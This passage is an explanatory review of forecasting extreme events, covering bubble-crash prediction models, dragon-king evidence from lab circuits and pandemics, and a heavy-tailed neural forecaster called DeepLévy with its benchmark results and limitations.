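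In markets, the proposed warning sign is faster-than-exponential growth. If dx/dt = λx^(1+δ) with δ above 0, the percentage growth rate rises with x, and x would become infinite after a time 1/(δλx^δ). With the running example's growth rate and δ = 0.1, that time is 105 steps from x = 1 and 66 steps from x = 100. The price must leave this path before then, so fitting the curve gives a latest date for the end of the bubble. The reset model gives no such date, because its percentage growth rate is constant.

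The strongest evidence comes from the laboratory. In *Predictability and Suppression of Extreme Events in a Chaotic System* (2013), Cavalcante, Sornette and colleagues studied a pair of coupled chaotic electronic circuits whose largest bursts happened more often than the power law that fitted the smaller ones would predict. They identified what caused these bursts, forecast them in real time and prevented them with tiny corrections.

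The evidence from markets is weaker. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2013), by Brée and Joseph, tested Sornette's bubble model on 11 crashes of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven crashes gave fitted parameters within the ranges that Sornette and a coauthor had specified. Brée and Joseph thought the model could have predicted the 2008 crash, but they rejected the model's underlying mechanism. A test on known crashes also leaves out false alarms, which matter as much to an investor.

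Pandemics show no sign of a dragon king, an event too large to come from the same distribution as the rest. Under the distribution that Cirillo and Taleb fitted, the largest of 25 epidemics would be at least as deadly as the Black Death 63% of the time.

### Neural forecasts with heavy tails

Many neural forecasting models output the parameters of a normal distribution, which makes extremes far too unlikely. *DeepLévy* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replaces the normal distribution with a mixture of stable laws. For each future step, the network outputs several of these laws and their weights, so the tail can become heavier or more skewed as conditions change. Stable laws generally have no simple formula for their density, which rules out the usual training method, so the network learns to match the characteristic function, a transform of the distribution that does have a formula.

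They tested the model on hourly Bitcoin returns, daily COVID-19 cases and artificial data drawn from stable laws. The table shows results averaged over all three. Lower CRPS is better, and the ideal value in the last column is 99.5%.

| Forecast distribution | CRPS | CRPS for the tail | Outcomes inside the 99.5% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.317 | 0.583 | 93.2% |
| Mixture of Student t distributions | 0.266 | 0.479 | 96.5% |
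| DeepLévy | 0.293 | 0.461 | 97.6% |

DeepLévy gave the best forecasts of extremes, though only by a small margin, and was about 10% worse than the Student t mixture overall. Most of the improvement over the normal distribution came from using a heavy-tailed distribution of any kind. Outcomes still fell outside DeepLévy's 99.5% range almost five times as often as they should have, and more than six times as often for COVID-19 cases.

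The tests also favour heavy-tailed models. For Bitcoin and COVID-19, Yang and colleagues scored the forecasts only on periods chosen for being extreme, so the results are weak evidence of performance in calm periods. Their tail score uses limits that depend on the forecast, so the most accurate distribution may not always get the best score.

DeepLévy can only output stable exponents between 0.1 and 1.95, so all its forecasts have infinite variance. That suits the artificial data, which came from stable laws, but it is a doubtful assumption for most financial returns, whose tail exponents usually lie between 2 and 4. A Student t distribution can have any positive exponent, which may be one reason the mixture did better overall. When DeepLévy's exponent is 1 or less, its forecast has no mean, and Yang and colleagues use the location parameter of the stable law if they need a single number.
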